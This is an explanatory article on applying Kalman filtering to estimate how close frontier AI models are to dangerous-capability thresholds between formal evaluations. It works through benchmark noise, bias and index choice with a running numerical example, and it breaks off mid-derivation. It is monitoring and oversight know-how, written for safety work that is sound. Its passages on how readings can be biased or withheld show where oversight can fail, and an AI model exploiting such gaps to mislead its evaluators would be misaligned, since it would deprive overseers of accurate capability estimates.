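# Tracking a dangerous AI capability between evaluations with a Kalman filter

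## What is being tracked, and what can be seen between evaluations

A Kalman filter estimates a quantity that nobody can observe directly, using a model of how the quantity changes and a series of imperfect measurements of it. Rudolf Kalman published the method in 1960, and NASA's engineers soon adopted it to navigate the Apollo spacecraft. They had two rough estimates of the spacecraft's position, one calculated from the laws of motion and one from instrument readings, and they used the filter to decide how much weight to give each.

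Companies that build advanced AI systems face a similar problem. Every few months they test their models thoroughly for abilities that could do great harm. Those abilities can grow between tests, and the evidence available in the meantime is frequent and easy to collect but not very reliable. A filter could turn that evidence into a running estimate of how capable the system has become.

### Capabilities, thresholds and evaluations

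A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone break into a power grid or make a biological weapon. To try to prevent such harm, developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the harm becomes plausible, and plan precautions for when a model reaches them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Google sets each one by identifying the foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them.

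A scheduled evaluation is a thorough test of how close a model is to a threshold. Much of the work is elicitation, which means finding the prompting, tools and computing budget that bring out what the model can do. The evaluation measures the latent level, which is how capable the system really is at the dangerous task, and a filter would track that level afterwards. Nobody can observe the latent level directly, and even a very good evaluation measures it with some error.

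Automated AI research is a useful case because the threshold set for it by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came into dispute between two scheduled reports. The fear is that if AI systems can do the work of improving AI systems, progress will outrun society's capacity to manage it. Anthropic has redefined its threshold more than once. Until February 2026, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the next threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic then switched to a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. An April update to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained that this meant doubling the rate of overall progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity.

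Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates with much uncertainty that AI would have to speed up human researchers about tenfold to keep overall progress at twice its old rate, because the computing power for experiments does not grow to match. By Cotra's account, Anthropic meets the threshold in the July version of the policy when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's own research work is a plausible cause.

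Anthropic published its latest periodic assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), in August. In the first week of November, the company stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote independently, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. About three months after a scheduled report, then, informed people disagreed about whether the company had crossed it. Outsiders can hardly settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

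### Why there are gaps, and what the rules ask for in them

Developers can't simply evaluate all the time, because good evaluations are slow and hurrying them makes them worse. Anthropic once aimed to evaluate its models every three months. In October 2024 it reported that its latest round had finished three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. There is a case for the longer interval, since rushed evaluations tend to understate what a model can do, and in a safety test that is worse than overstating it.

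Evaluators are also short of money and staff. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity delays some measurements and leads the organisation to skip some models. New tests cost more as models improve, because the tasks have to be longer and people have to do them first for comparison. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that for fifty new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting every task, the comparison alone would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

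Companies test at intervals, and their rules for what happens in between differ. Google ties its full assessment to the first release of a new frontier model outside the company, with an exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Later versions get a lighter check at the end of a round of post-training (further training that adapts a model after the main run). This check uses the model's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks, and Google may add cut-down versions of its dangerous-capability tests. Google repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. It also sets alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

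Williams and Freund write that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, committed the company to a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, reaching version 3.4 in July. One of the revisions changed how it handles updates on individual models between reports.

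The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the fullest provisions for the time between evaluations. It is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess risk continuously. They run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automatic, at trigger points that each developer defines by time, training compute, stage of development or similar measures. They also monitor the model once it is on the market and take account of serious incidents. If any of this raises concern, they broaden the assessment or repeat it in full. Developers must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will come out within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one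 already judged safe.

These rules produce plenty of evidence between full assessments but don't prescribe how to combine it. Each developer has to decide, for example, what a slightly high benchmark score, a jump in usage and two odd incidents indicate together.

### What a gap costs

How much this matters depends on how fast the latent level moves. METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put its doubling time at about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Over a gap of *t* months the horizon therefore grows by a factor of

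2^(*t* / 3.6)

which is about 1.8 for three months and 3.2 for six. The longest horizon that they measured for a public model on their newer, harder tasks was 27 hours, a little over three working days. At the same pace it would reach about 48 hours after three months and 86 after six, which is more than two working weeks. An evaluator who tested for the first kind of task in December would be looking at the second kind by June.

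The 3.6-month doubling time is an estimate, and earlier estimates were longer. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days on a newly enlarged set of tasks and 165 days on the old set. At those rates, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.6 or 2.2 in six months. The same multiple also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This unevenness is mostly between 2 and 30 minutes. Elsewhere, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes a human, so doublings are a tolerable unit for models whose horizons are already hours long.

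A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are too clean. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. If the threshold concerns real research, as Anthropic's does, this comparison is a good reason to think that the relevant capability grows by less than a factor of 3.2 in a six-month gap between evaluations. The comparison matters less for a threshold on cyberattacks, because an attacker can often try again easily, and a model that succeeds half the time, or even a tenth of the time, may be good enough.

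### Three kinds of reading

A reading is any observed number that depends on the latent level. Three kinds are available between evaluations:

- A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of tasks, which a developer can often obtain within days of finishing a new version.
- Usage telemetry is what the developer's logs reveal about how people use the model, for instance the share of long programming jobs that it finishes without help.
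- An incident count is the number of harmful events involving the model that come to light in a given period, such as break-ins where the attackers relied on it.

A signatory of the EU code should already be collecting some data of all three kinds. The lighter-touch evaluations yield scores, and the European Commission lists privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs among its examples of monitoring. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Both deadlines run from when the developer learns of its model's involvement, which may be long after the event.

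### Noise, bias and the words for them

Suppose a model's latent level is 100 on some index, and it scores 97, 99, 99 and 105 on four versions of the same benchmark. The average is 100, but the individual scores are off by −3, −1, −1 and +5. Errors like these, which fall on either side of the latent level and tend to cancel out, are noise. The variance measures the size of the noise by averaging the squared errors, which here gives (9 + 1 + 1 + 25) / 4 = 9. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so here it is 3 index points. When errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of scores land within one standard deviation of the latent level and about 95% within two.

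Now suppose some of the questions had leaked into the model's training data, raising every score by 4 points to 101, 103, 103 and 109. The variance is still 9, but the average is now 104, and more testing with the leaked questions won't bring it down. This persistent error in one direction is called bias. Averaging four independent scores cuts the variance of the noise from 9 to 2.25, but the bias is still 4 points.

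Correlation measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such tendency. The errors in two test scores can be correlated because they share a source, such as a badly chosen set of tools used in both tests. Averaging the scores then reduces the error less. If each score has variance 9, their average has variance 4.5 when the errors are uncorrelated, 6.75 when the correlation is 0.5, and 9, the same as a single score, when the correlation is 1.

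Measurements of AI capability are both noisy and biased, enough to matter. In early 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks and to a test on which the model could already do nearly all the tasks. The interval spans about 3.6 doublings, or some thirteen months of progress at the pace METR measured in November, so an evaluator could hardly have learned from this one measurement what had changed since a test six months earlier.

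*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), relaxes METR's assumption that the time humans need for each task is exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, but a bias in the times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. A tracker with that bias in its readings would therefore get the speed of progress about right but misdate when a threshold is crossed by more than four months.

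### What a filter would add

A filter keeps an estimate of the latent level and the variance of that estimate, and revises both whenever a reading arrives. Charts of benchmark scores usually lack the variance. With it, an evaluator can calculate the probability that the level has already passed the threshold, and can see that probability rise as time passes after a scheduled evaluation. The estimate and its variance would also help with another duty under the EU code, in which the European Commission has developers estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any so far, and lets them answer with a probability distribution. These uses depend on describing the errors correctly. A standard filter treats errors as noise, so an unrecognised bias will shift the estimate without increasing the stated variance.

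No published system appears to run a Kalman filter on a dangerous capability, so anyone who wants one has to design it. In an invented example, a scheduled evaluation puts the latent capability level at 100 with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2). The danger threshold is 110, and the level has been drifting upwards by 1.1 points a month. Three months later, drift alone would put the level at 103.3, and a benchmark reading comes in at 105 with a variance of 9. The filter's new estimate will lie between 103.3 and 105, nearer to whichever has the smaller variance.

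## How the Kalman filter works, step by step

Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, worked out how far an estimate should move when a new reading arrives. The solution is recursive. Each new estimate depends only on the previous estimate, its variance and the latest reading, so an evaluator can run the filter for years without going back to old data. The method needs two equations, one for how the latent level moves and one for how a reading depends on that level.

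### The two equations

If time runs in months, the simplest equation for the latent level is

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + d + wₜ

where xₜ is the latent level in month t and xₜ₋₁ is the level a month earlier. The drift, d, is the change that the evaluator expects each month. The process noise, wₜ, is the rest of the change, which nobody could have predicted, and its variance is Q. In the invented example the drift is 1.1 points a month. Let Q be 1. If the noise follows a bell curve, the level then rises by between 0.1 and 2.1 points in about two months out of three.

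The equation for a reading is

zₜ = xₜ + vₜ

where zₜ is the reading and vₜ is the measurement noise, with variance R. For the benchmark in the example R is 9.

An evaluator sees zₜ but never xₜ, wₜ or vₜ. When a score is higher than expected, the model may be more capable than the evaluator thought, or noise in the test may have raised the score, and the evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. The filter divides the gap between the actual and expected scores between these two explanations in proportion to their variances.

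The filter's estimate of the latent level is m, and its variance is P. The symbols m⁻ and P⁻ denote their values just before a reading comes in.

### Predicting

Once a month the filter carries the estimate forward:

m⁻ = m + d

P⁻ = P + Q

On the right-hand side, m and P are last month's values. The drift moves the estimate. The process noise is as likely to push the level down as up, so it adds to the error without moving the estimate. The filter works in variances rather than standard deviations because only the variances of unrelated errors add up.

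After the scheduled evaluation, the estimate is 100 with a variance of 4. The prediction is 101.1 with a variance of 5 after one month, 102.2 with a variance of 6 after two, and 103.3 with a variance of 7 after three. Over those three months, the standard deviation grows from 2 points to 2.6.

No readings came in during the first two months, and the filter needed no special rule for that. When there is no observation, the predicted mean and variance become the new estimate, as *Dynamic Likelihood Filter* (2017) states. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) relies on this in AI training, where it runs a small Kalman filter for each prompt in a training set to track how difficult that prompt is for the model. Only the prompts just used in training get an update. The rest keep their old estimates, and their variances grow by Q at every step.

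So an evaluator with a gap in the data should leave it empty rather than fill it with a guess or the last score. If nothing arrived for six months, the estimate would be 106.6 with a variance of 10. But predicting through a gap is right only if the reading is missing for reasons unrelated to the capability level. If a developer withholds scores because they are alarmingly high, their absence is evidence of a high level, which these equations don't account for.

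### Updating, and where the gain comes from

After three months the benchmark score of 105 arrives. The evaluator now has two estimates of the same quantity, a prediction of 103.3 with a variance of 7 and a reading of 105 with a variance of 9. The obvious thing to do is to take a weighted average. If the reading gets weight K and the prediction gets the remaining 1 − K, the new estimate is

m = (1 − K) m⁻ + K z

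or, rearranged,

m = m⁻ + K (z − m⁻)

The term in brackets is the forecast error, also called the innovation. Here it is 105 − 103.3 = 1.7 points. K is the gain, the share of the forecast error that the filter adds to its estimate.

Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, find the best gain with a short calculation. As long as the errors in the prediction and the reading are uncorrelated, the weighted average has variance

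(1 − K)² P⁻ + K² R

A gain of 0 ignores the reading and leaves the variance at 7. A gain of 1 throws away the prediction and gives 9. Equal weights give 4, which is already well below either. To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to K and set the result to zero:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

In the example this is 7 / (7 + 9), or 0.44. Putting the best gain back into the formula for the variance simplifies it to

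P = (1 − K) P⁻

which gives 0.5625 × 7 = 3.9. The new estimate is 103.3 + 0.4375 × 1.7 = 104.0.

The gain therefore compares two variances. If the prediction is much more certain than the reading, K is close to 0 and the estimate hardly moves; if the reading is much more certain, K is close to 1 and the estimate jumps to it. Pei and colleagues use the example of two thermometers on a computer chip, one of them more advanced. It is tempting to discard the worse thermometer, but its measurement still contains information, and the best average gives it some weight. The same result is easier to remember in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance. Precisions add:

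1/P = 1/P⁻ + 1/R

The variance also changes fairly little near its minimum. Any gain between 0.3 and 0.6 would have kept it below 4.4, so an evaluator who gets the gain somewhat wrong loses little accuracy on a single update.

| Month | Step | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scheduled evaluation | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | Predict | 101.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | Predict | 102.2 | 6.0 |
| 3 | Predict | 103.3 | 7.0 |
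| 3 | Update with a reading of 105 | 104.0 | 3.9 |

One benchmark score has reduced the variance to about its level after the scheduled evaluation. The benchmark is much noisier than the evaluation, but the filter combined the score with the prediction, which supplied the rest of the information.

Although the score was higher than expected, it reduced the probability that the level was already above the danger threshold of 110. If all the errors follow bell curves, that probability fell from about 0.6% just before the score arrived to about 0.1% afterwards. This happened because the score raised the estimate by only 0.7 points while cutting the standard deviation from 2.6 to 2.0. Much of the earlier 0.6% came from uncertainty that had built up over three months without an evaluation.

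The next month's prediction starts from the values 104.0 and 3.9. Pei and colleagues show that taking in readings one at a time loses no information compared with storing them all and averaging them at the end.

### What the filter assumes, and what each assumption buys

Both relations have to be linear. An extra point of latent level must add a fixed amount to next month's level and a fixed amount to the reading, wherever on the scale the point falls. Because the relations are linear, the filter can calculate the new mean and variance from the old ones, without any other information about the distribution.

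A linear relation doesn't have to be one for one. If each point of latent level moves the reading by H points, the equations for an update become

K = H P⁻ / (H² P⁻ + R)

m = m⁻ + K (z − H m⁻)

P = (1 − K H) P⁻

With H at 0.5 and R still at 9, a reading would cut the variance only from 7 to 5.9. *State Estimation* (2026) recommends the filter for problems where both relations are roughly linear. Benchmark scores flatten out as models approach full marks, so a single value of H can't describe them over their whole range. Nonlinear versions of the filter exist for such cases.

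The evaluator also has to know Q and R, because these two variances and the variance of the starting estimate determine every gain the filter will use. The gain depends only on their relative sizes. If the evaluator doubled all three, the gain in the example would still be 0.44 and the estimate still 104.0, but the reported variance would be 7.9. A filter can therefore track the level well while reporting a variance that is far too large or too small.

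According to *Observer-Side Parameter Estimation For Adaptive Control* (2017), engineers typically find R by testing the sensor in advance and use Q as a "tuning knob" for their confidence in the model. Uhlmann and Julier (2022), in *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter*, point out that nobody can determine such variances exactly in practice. They recommend instead choosing values large enough for the reported variance to be an upper limit on the expected squared error. That suits safety work, but overstating R alone lowers the gain, so the tracker takes longer to respond to a real jump in capability.

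The estimate is unbiased if the process noise, the measurement noise and the error in the scheduled evaluation that started the tracker all have a mean of zero. A known offset, such as the drift in the level, doesn't bias the estimate, because the evaluator can subtract it. An unknown offset, such as 4 points from leaked questions, would make the new estimate too high by 0.44 × 4, or about 1.8 points.

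The filter can discard old readings because it assumes that noise is independent over time. For process noise, this means a fast month doesn't make the next month more likely to be fast, so three months add only 3 to the variance. If the same shock recurred in all three months, they would add 9, and the prediction would have a variance of 13 instead of 7. Independence is a strong assumption for AI progress, because one good training method may speed up progress for several months.

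For measurement noise, independence means that each reading has a new error. If the evaluator repeats the benchmark the next day with the same badly chosen tools and gets the same error, the filter still treats the second score as new evidence and reports a variance of 2.7. The true variance is 4.4, up from 3.9 after one score, because the estimate now gives the repeated error too much weight. *Data-driven Optimal Filtering for Linear Systems with Unknown Noise Covariances* (2023) notes that the errors need only be uncorrelated, a weaker condition than independence, for the filter to give the best linear estimate.

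The last assumption is that process noise is independent of measurement noise. This lets the filter treat the prediction and the reading as separate pieces of evidence, so the formula for the variance of their average has no covariance term. The assumption could plausibly fail if a developer trained a new version on problems that resemble the benchmark, which would raise the model's real ability a little and its score a lot. The level and the error in the reading would then jump together.

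The evaluator can fix this failure if they know the covariance of the two noises, C, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. *Testing quantum mechanics* (2013) uses a standard method, which rewrites the equation for the level so that the part of the process noise correlated with the measurement noise becomes a separate term. The remaining process noise has variance Q − C²/R and is uncorrelated with the measurement noise, so the ordinary filter works again. Finding C would be the hard part for an AI benchmark.

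### What changes without bell curves

These assumptions don't require the noise to be Gaussian (to follow a bell curve). Many authors have written that it must be, and Uhlmann and Julier give a page of examples from fields as different as radar and neuroscience. They trace the confusion to the filter's history. Kalman derived the filter by minimising the average squared error, which involves only means and variances. He added as a corollary that, with Gaussian noise, the estimate and its variance describe the exact probability distribution of the level. In 1964 Ho and Lee derived the same filter from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Most textbooks use their derivation, which does require Gaussian noise.

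Even when the noise isn't Gaussian, the filter has the smallest average squared error of any linear estimator, meaning any method whose estimate is a weighted sum of the readings plus a constant. A nonlinear method may do better, sometimes much better. For example, if a benchmark is usually accurate but occasionally wildly wrong, a sensible method would give a wild score less weight than an ordinary one, whereas the Kalman filter gives both the same weight.

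The evaluator also loses the ability to calculate exact probabilities. Uhlmann and Julier point out that knowing the mean squared error of a position estimate is not enough to calculate the probability that it is within one metre of the truth. The same problem applies to the probability that a capability has crossed a danger threshold. In the example, the estimate is 6.0 points below the threshold, with a standard deviation of 2.0. With Gaussian noise, the chance that the estimate is too low by at least 6.0 points is 0.13%. If the evaluator knows only the variance, the chance could be as high as 10%. This is the best available limit, and it comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for distributions of every shape.

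The true probability is likely much closer to the smaller figure, since only very odd distributions reach Cantelli's limit. But the 0.13% comes from the far tail of a bell curve, where an evaluator has the least evidence that the curve is right. The estimate of 104.0 and the variance of 3.9 are much more reliable than any small probability calculated from them.

### Why a surprising reading does not widen the stated uncertainty

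The formulas for P⁻, K and P contain Q, R and the previous variance, but not the reading z. The reported variance therefore depends on how noisy the readings are and when they arrive, but not on their values. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that the same is true of the general filter with many variables, where the update of the variance is independent of the data, while the update of the mean depends on both the variance and the data.

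The derivation from Bayes' rule shows why. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) works through it for a single variable. The method is to multiply two bell curves, one for the prediction and one for the reading, which amounts to adding their exponents. Leaving out a constant factor, the sum in the example is

(x − 103.3)² / 7 + (105 − x)² / 9

This is a parabola in x, the latent level. The coefficient of x², 1/7 + 1/9, determines how narrow the parabola is and does not depend on the score. Changing the score from 105 to 95 or 125 only slides the curve sideways.

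An evaluator can calculate a whole year of variances before collecting any data, and so compare testing schedules in advance. With one benchmark reading every three months, the variance in the example would settle at about 6.9 just before each reading and 3.9 just after, with a gain of 0.43. Monthly readings of the same quality would lower the variance after each reading to 2.5, with a gain of 0.28. As *Data-driven Optimal Filtering for Linear Systems with Unknown Noise Covariances* explains, engineers often calculate the final gain beforehand and use it throughout.

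The disadvantage is that the filter reports the same variance however far a reading is from the forecast. Suppose the benchmark score after three months had been 119.3 instead of 105. Forecast errors in the example should have a variance of P⁻ + R = 16, or a standard deviation of 4. This error is 16 points, or four standard deviations, and with Gaussian noise an error that large should happen about once in 16,000 readings. The filter adds 7 points to its estimate, bringing it to 110.3, just over the danger threshold, but still reports a variance of 3.9, as it did for the score of 105.

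If the assumptions were exactly true, that would be correct, and the evaluator would have seen a very rare event. More likely, an assumption is false. The level may have jumped to somewhere near 119, or the score may be worthless and the level still near 103. The estimate of 110.3 lies between these two levels, and its standard deviation of 2 points nearly rules out both.

Other filters behave differently. Roth, Ardeshiri and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing Using Student's t Distribution*, replace the bell curve with Student's t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but makes extreme values much more common. In one of their comparisons a value more than 3 units from the centre has a probability of 0.27% under the bell curve and 4.4% under the t distribution. Their filter moves the estimate just as the Kalman filter does, but then multiplies the squared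 width of the distribution by a factor that depends on the forecast error. With the heavy tails that they use in their examples, and a single reading, this factor is

(3 + e² / (P⁻ + R)) / 4

where e is the forecast error. Taking 7 and 9 as the squared widths of the prediction and the reading, the factor is 0.8 for the score of 105 and 4.75 for the score of 119.3. The surprising score would leave the evaluator with a squared width of 18.7, where an ordinary one would leave 3.1. As the tails become lighter the factor approaches 1, and the method turns into the Kalman filter.

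Even this is an approximation. Roth and colleagues also calculated the exact distribution numerically for a simulated quantity with heavy-tailed noise. Twice in the run, an outlying reading conflicted with the prediction. The distribution became heavily skewed in one case and split into two peaks in the other. Two peaks would fairly describe what an evaluator knows after a score of 119.3, but a Kalman filter can't produce them. Anyone who uses one to watch for a dangerous capability has to check the forecast errors as well as the variance, because only the errors show that something unexpected has happened.

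## Choosing the level to track and how it moves

The evaluator has to choose what the filter tracks, and that choice affects how to read a surprising score. A finished model hardly changes, so a jump in its score probably comes from the test. If the filter tracks a company's best model, a jump may be real, because that level can improve suddenly whenever the company trains a new model. The evaluator also has to choose a scale for the level and an equation for how it moves from month to month.

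### Whose capability

The simplest choice is to track a single model. Its weights stay the same after training, so each new score measures nearly the same level. People may still get more out of the model as they improve the prompts and software around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes an internal survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the surrounding software.

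For a threshold on automated AI research, the evaluator should track the developer's best model, released or not, because a model can speed up research as soon as staff can use it. Anthropic's staff got wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions two internal models that the company has no plans to release.

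If the worry is misuse by the public, an evaluator should track the level of the best model that anyone can use. Mythos Preview raised the level of Anthropic's best model but not that of its best public model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so they have the same latent level, but Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone, blocks some biology and cybersecurity requests that Mythos 5.1 allows for vetted users. An evaluator should track the latent level and judge the safeguards separately, since someone may get around them without any change in capability.

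### Which scale

A general index combines many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the method behind it. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to fit a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark on a single scale, with an S-shaped curve linking the two to the scores. No model has to take every test. The fit uses no information about dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A Kalman filter can represent this trend well with a constant drift.

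However, a general index can hide differences in the specific ability being tracked. Anthropic's index scored Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 on its release, slightly above Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3. But in a test of turning known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. A tracker for a cyberattack threshold that relied on the general index would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

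The alternative is a domain index, such as Epoch's cyber version of the ECI. Ho and colleagues note that their method works on a chosen set of benchmarks if enough models have been tested on them. That is hard to arrange in cybersecurity. Only one of their 38 benchmarks, Cybench, was about cybersecurity. Anthropic later stopped using it, and then another cybersecurity benchmark, CyberGym, because recent models had largely saturated them. A domain index is therefore based on fewer tests and is noisier. If errors on different benchmarks are independent, an index with ten benchmarks has about six times the variance of one with sixty. A domain index can also still mix several abilities. The UK AI Security Institute found Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly good at attacking simulated company networks, despite their difference on the Firefox test.

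Time horizon is a third possible scale, but the filter should track its logarithm, because a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by more hours each month while its logarithm rises by a steady 0.28 doublings a month. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line predicting the logarithm of the horizon from their capability score explained 85% of the variation between models. Each unit of capability multiplied the horizon by about 40, so a rise of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling roughly every four months. An evaluator can use such a line to convert between the two scales. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* does this for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, using index values that its author had to read off Anthropic's chart.

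Hours of skilled work are easier to relate to a danger than index points are, but they are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic reports that METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities from the results.

Whatever the scale, someone has to place the danger threshold on it. The threshold of 110 points in the running example is useful only if there is reason to think that a model at 110 can do the dangerous thing. Anthropic has linked scores to a capability in this way for CoBench, an internal test in which a model looks for the causes of faults that the company's engineers once solved. It thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and perhaps much more. CoBench also ranks recent models differently from the company's general index, on which Mythos 5.1 was slightly ahead of Opus 5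 rather than slightly behind it.

### Anthropic's index as a series of readings

Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI, is probably the closest public series to what an evaluator would feed to a filter. According to the Anthropic card for Mythos Preview, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 points. AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's because few tests and models link the internal data with the public data. Anthropic can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, with wider error bars when the subset is small. The 95% intervals come from fitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks.

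These are the most recent AECI scores that Anthropic has reported:

| Model | Score at launch | Score in the September fit | 95% interval in September | Benchmarks in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |

The score for Mythos 5 fell by 1.8 points without any change in the model, because Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks. Anthropic notes that the shifts are well within the error bars, but they are large compared with the gains a tracker has to measure. On the September fit, Mythos 5.1 is 2.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. An evaluator who compared Mythos 5.1's September score with Mythos 5's launch score would have found a gain of only 0.7 points. With an index like this, the evaluator has to rerun the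 filter from the start on each new fit, and loses the convenience of never returning to old data.

The interval for Mythos 5.1 is 10.8 points wide. On a bell curve, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.8 and a variance of 7.6, close to the 9 in the running example. This variance may be too small, because random subsets containing 80% of the same benchmarks overlap heavily, so their results differ less than results from fresh sets of benchmarks would. For a plain average, the spread across such subsets is only half the true standard error, so an evaluator who took R from such intervals without correcting for the overlap could be using a quarter of the right variance. The interval also extends further above the estimate (7.0 points) than below it (3.8), probably because most of the benchmarks are now too easy and so constrain the estimate of a model's level better from below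 than from above.

A filter that tracks a company's best model should not treat every new model's score as a measurement of the best one. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 on a set of 11 evaluations on which Mythos Preview had scored 158.3. Feeding the 155.5 to the filter would lower the estimate, even though Anthropic's best model was as capable as before. The lower score shows only that the best model is probably at least that capable.

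Taking the highest score creates the opposite problem. If two models are equally capable and each score has a standard deviation of 3, the higher score will be 1.7 points too high on average. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 5 shows that the choice can be unclear. At launch, the company called Opus 5 statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5 and left it out of the frontier, the series of models that each set a new high. By September, it was describing Opus 5 as its previous frontier.

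### Equations for the motion

The simplest equation is the random walk:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + wₜ

The level is as likely to fall as to rise, so the best prediction is the last estimate. This suits a single finished model, with a small Q to allow for better prompting and tools. It suits a frontier badly. In the running example, a random walk would predict 100 after three months instead of 103.3, and the reading of 105 would bring the estimate to 102.2 instead of 104.0. The shortfall also persists. If the true level rises by D between readings, and the filter expects no rise, its estimate after each update settles below the true level by

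D (1 − K) / K

With a reading every three months, D is 3.3 and K is 0.43, so the estimate is 4.3 points too low. The level would pass the danger threshold almost four months before the estimate did.

Adding a drift gives the equation that the running example uses:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + d + wₜ

Its drift of 1.1 points a month is realistic for the AECI. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it fitted a line to the eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year, or 1.13 a month. The slope is uncertain, and the resulting error grows with the time between evaluations. If the drift has a standard error of 10%, or 0.11 points a month, it adds 0.11 to the variance after three months and 0.44 after six, while process noise adds 3 and 6. This uncertainty is therefore minor as long as the pace stays the same.

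To allow for a changing pace, the evaluator can let the drift follow its own random walk:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + dₜ₋₁ + wₜ

dₜ = dₜ₋₁ + uₜ

The noise uₜ has variance U. The filter now estimates both the level and the drift. Besides the variance of the level, P, it keeps the variance of the drift, V, and the covariance between the two errors, B. Each month they become

P⁻ = P + 2B + V + Q

B⁻ = B + V

V⁻ = V + U

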